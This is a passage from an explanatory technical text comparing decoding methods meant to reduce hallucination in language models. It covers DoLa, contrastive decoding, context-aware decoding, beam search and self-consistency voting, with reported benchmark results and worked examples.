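| Natural Questions, exact answers | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning about facts | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 88.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |

Neither method gained more than 0.7 points on the two sets of ordinary factual questions. DoLa again made answers to TruthfulQA more informative but less truthful. PruneCD improved both, but Yu and colleagues had chosen which layers to skip based on results on TruthfulQA's validation questions, so the method was partly tuned to that test.

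They also found a reason for DoLa's small effect. Across 1,000 trivia prompts, the early layer gave almost the same probability to every token in the vocabulary. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, averaged 11.75, close to this model's maximum of about 11.76. DoLa divides the final layer's probabilities by the early layer's, and dividing them all by nearly the same number leaves the top token unchanged.

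DoLa still does well on multiple-choice tests. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) reran it on six models in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. On TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, DoLa raised accuracy from 30.8 to 35.1 percent for Mistral 7B and from 31.5 to 36.8 percent for Gemma 7B. Their variant, which uses attention patterns to choose the early layer, gave nearly the same results on these two models. A multiple-choice test only compares the listed answers, so a higher score does not show that the model would write the correct answer on its own.

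Confident errors are especially hard to correct. *The Alignment Paradox* tested a simplified version of DoLa on 324 wrong answers that Llama 3 8B had given with an average token probability of at least 95 percent. This version contrasted the last layer with a fixed layer only two or four layers below it. It removed 8.3 percent of the wrong answers, counting abstentions as well as corrections, and kept 97.1 percent of the right ones. In a separate analysis of Mistral 7B, the right token ranked below 50th in more than a third of confident errors, too low for a small adjustment to bring it to the top.

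### Contrasting a model with a weaker one

DoLa adapts contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022 to make text more fluent and coherent. Contrastive decoding subtracts a small model's log-probability for each token from a large model's, and uses the same kind of cutoff as DoLa. The rationale is that both models tend to produce the same faults, such as repetition, but the large model has more of the useful knowledge.

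The subtraction favours anything the large model does more than the small one, whether or not it concerns facts. Chuang and colleagues contrasted the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA with the 7-billion-parameter version. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful replies rose from 62.5 to 81.5 percent, but the share that said "I have no comment" also rose, from 38.1 to 62.7 percent. The prompt had offered this reply, and the researchers suspect its use rose because the larger model was better at following the prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 33.8 to 28.4 percent, perhaps because the subtraction also removed reasoning skills that the two models shared.

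Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed a more targeted method in *DeCoRe*. It masks only the attention heads thought to retrieve information from the context, then contrasts the masked model's predictions with those of the intact model.

### Gains that come from less randomness

A comparison with ordinary sampling can make rescoring look better than it is. The cutoff in DoLa and contrastive decoding removes low-ranked tokens, which by itself makes sampling more like greedy decoding. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) tested the cutoff alone on models that read images as well as text, and found that with sampling it matched several contrastive methods, although it does not target hallucination. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) likewise found that sampled answers became more like greedy ones as the cutoff tightened.

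CAD has a similar side effect even without a cutoff. If two tokens have equal logits without the document, CAD multiplies the gap between their logits with the document by 1 + α, as a lower temperature would. This does not explain the CAD results on NQ-Swap, where both CAD and the baseline used greedy decoding. In Lee and colleagues' sampling experiments, lowering the temperature raised the average score by only 0.2 points, compared with 4.0 for their two-contrast method.

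### Beam search

Beam search leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but compares longer stretches of text. At each step it extends several partial texts, called beams, by every possible token and keeps those with the highest total probability. With one beam, it is the same as greedy decoding.

Beam search with only two beams fixes the earlier birthday example, in which the model gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.30 and divided 0.70 among 365 dates that all began with "On". Greedy decoding picks "On", while beam search keeps both "On" and "I". At the next step, the best continuation of "On" has a probability of only 0.70 × 12/365, or 0.023, while "I don't" still has 0.30, so the program answers "I don't know".

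Beam search can correct an error caused by committing to a first word too early. It cannot help when the model gives a wrong complete answer a higher probability than the right one, as with Kelso and Peebles. It also shares the weakness of exact search, which often returned empty translations. According to *Beyond Tokens*, beam search works well when output length is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation. It is less suitable for dialogue and stories, and its output tends to be repetitive.

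### Choosing the most consistent answer

Another approach, often called self-consistency, samples several complete answers and keeps the most common one. If the program groups answers by meaning, each group's share of the samples approximates the total probability of that meaning.

Voting among sampled answers corrects the earlier answer about the most populous country in North America. Greedy decoding wrote "Canada", which had a probability of 25 percent, because the right answer's 55 percent was split among three wordings. In ten samples, the United States would appear five or six times on average and Canada two or three times. Voting would usually fix the birthday example too, because "I don't know" would appear at least twice in ten samples about 85 percent of the time, while the invented dates would rarely match each other.

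As more samples are drawn, the vote becomes more likely to select the model's most probable answer. When an answer is a single token with only one wording, greedy decoding already gives the most probable one, so voting cannot improve on it and would still give Kelso as Marwick's birthplace.

Long sampled answers seldom match each other in full, so *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) builds an answer gradually by repeatedly sampling sentences and selecting among them.

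Agreement between samples is a weaker sign of truth in post-trained models than in base models. *The Alignment Paradox* measured how much repeated answers differed in meaning. This measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in assistants, which is close to chance. Voting over ten samples removed 6.8 percent of the confident errors in Llama 3 8B. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA removed at least a third of every model's errors, though the models were presumably less confident in many of those errors.

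### What a gain says about the cause

If rescoring corrects more answers than chance would, and more than it spoils, then the model or the prompt contained usable evidence for the right answer, but that answer did not rank first. The case is strongest for CAD, because the document contained the answer, the baseline was greedy, and the related two-contrast method helped most where the model had memorised a competing answer. These results support the view that a strong prior can outweigh evidence in the prompt.

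The evidence from DoLa is weaker. Some of its gains on TruthfulQA came from fewer abstentions, and its gains on ordinary factual questions were close to zero. This could mean that the missing facts were not in the model, or that contrasting with an early layer whose output distribution is almost flat is a poor way to find them. Simhi and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation on at least some questions. They adjusted attention heads directly and corrected some errors on questions that the models had earlier answered correctly, so a failed contrast does not prove that the model lacks the fact.

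Rescoring cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. If no training text gave Marwick's birthplace, no layer contains it, and neither does a smaller model trained on the same text. Contrasting layers or models might move "Peebles" to the top, but it could just as easily move "Selkirk" there. Rescoring can't beat chance here for the same reason that no way of choosing a date from the model's probabilities can, because every layer would be the same whichever town was right.

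The remedy in that case is to abstain or consult an outside source. If a search finds the parish register, its text can go into the prompt, and CAD can help the model use it. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model still has to abstain. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving models passages that lacked the answer and instructing them to reply "unknown" when the answer was missing. With sampling, their two-contrast method raised the share of correct abstentions from 44 percent to only 50 percent.
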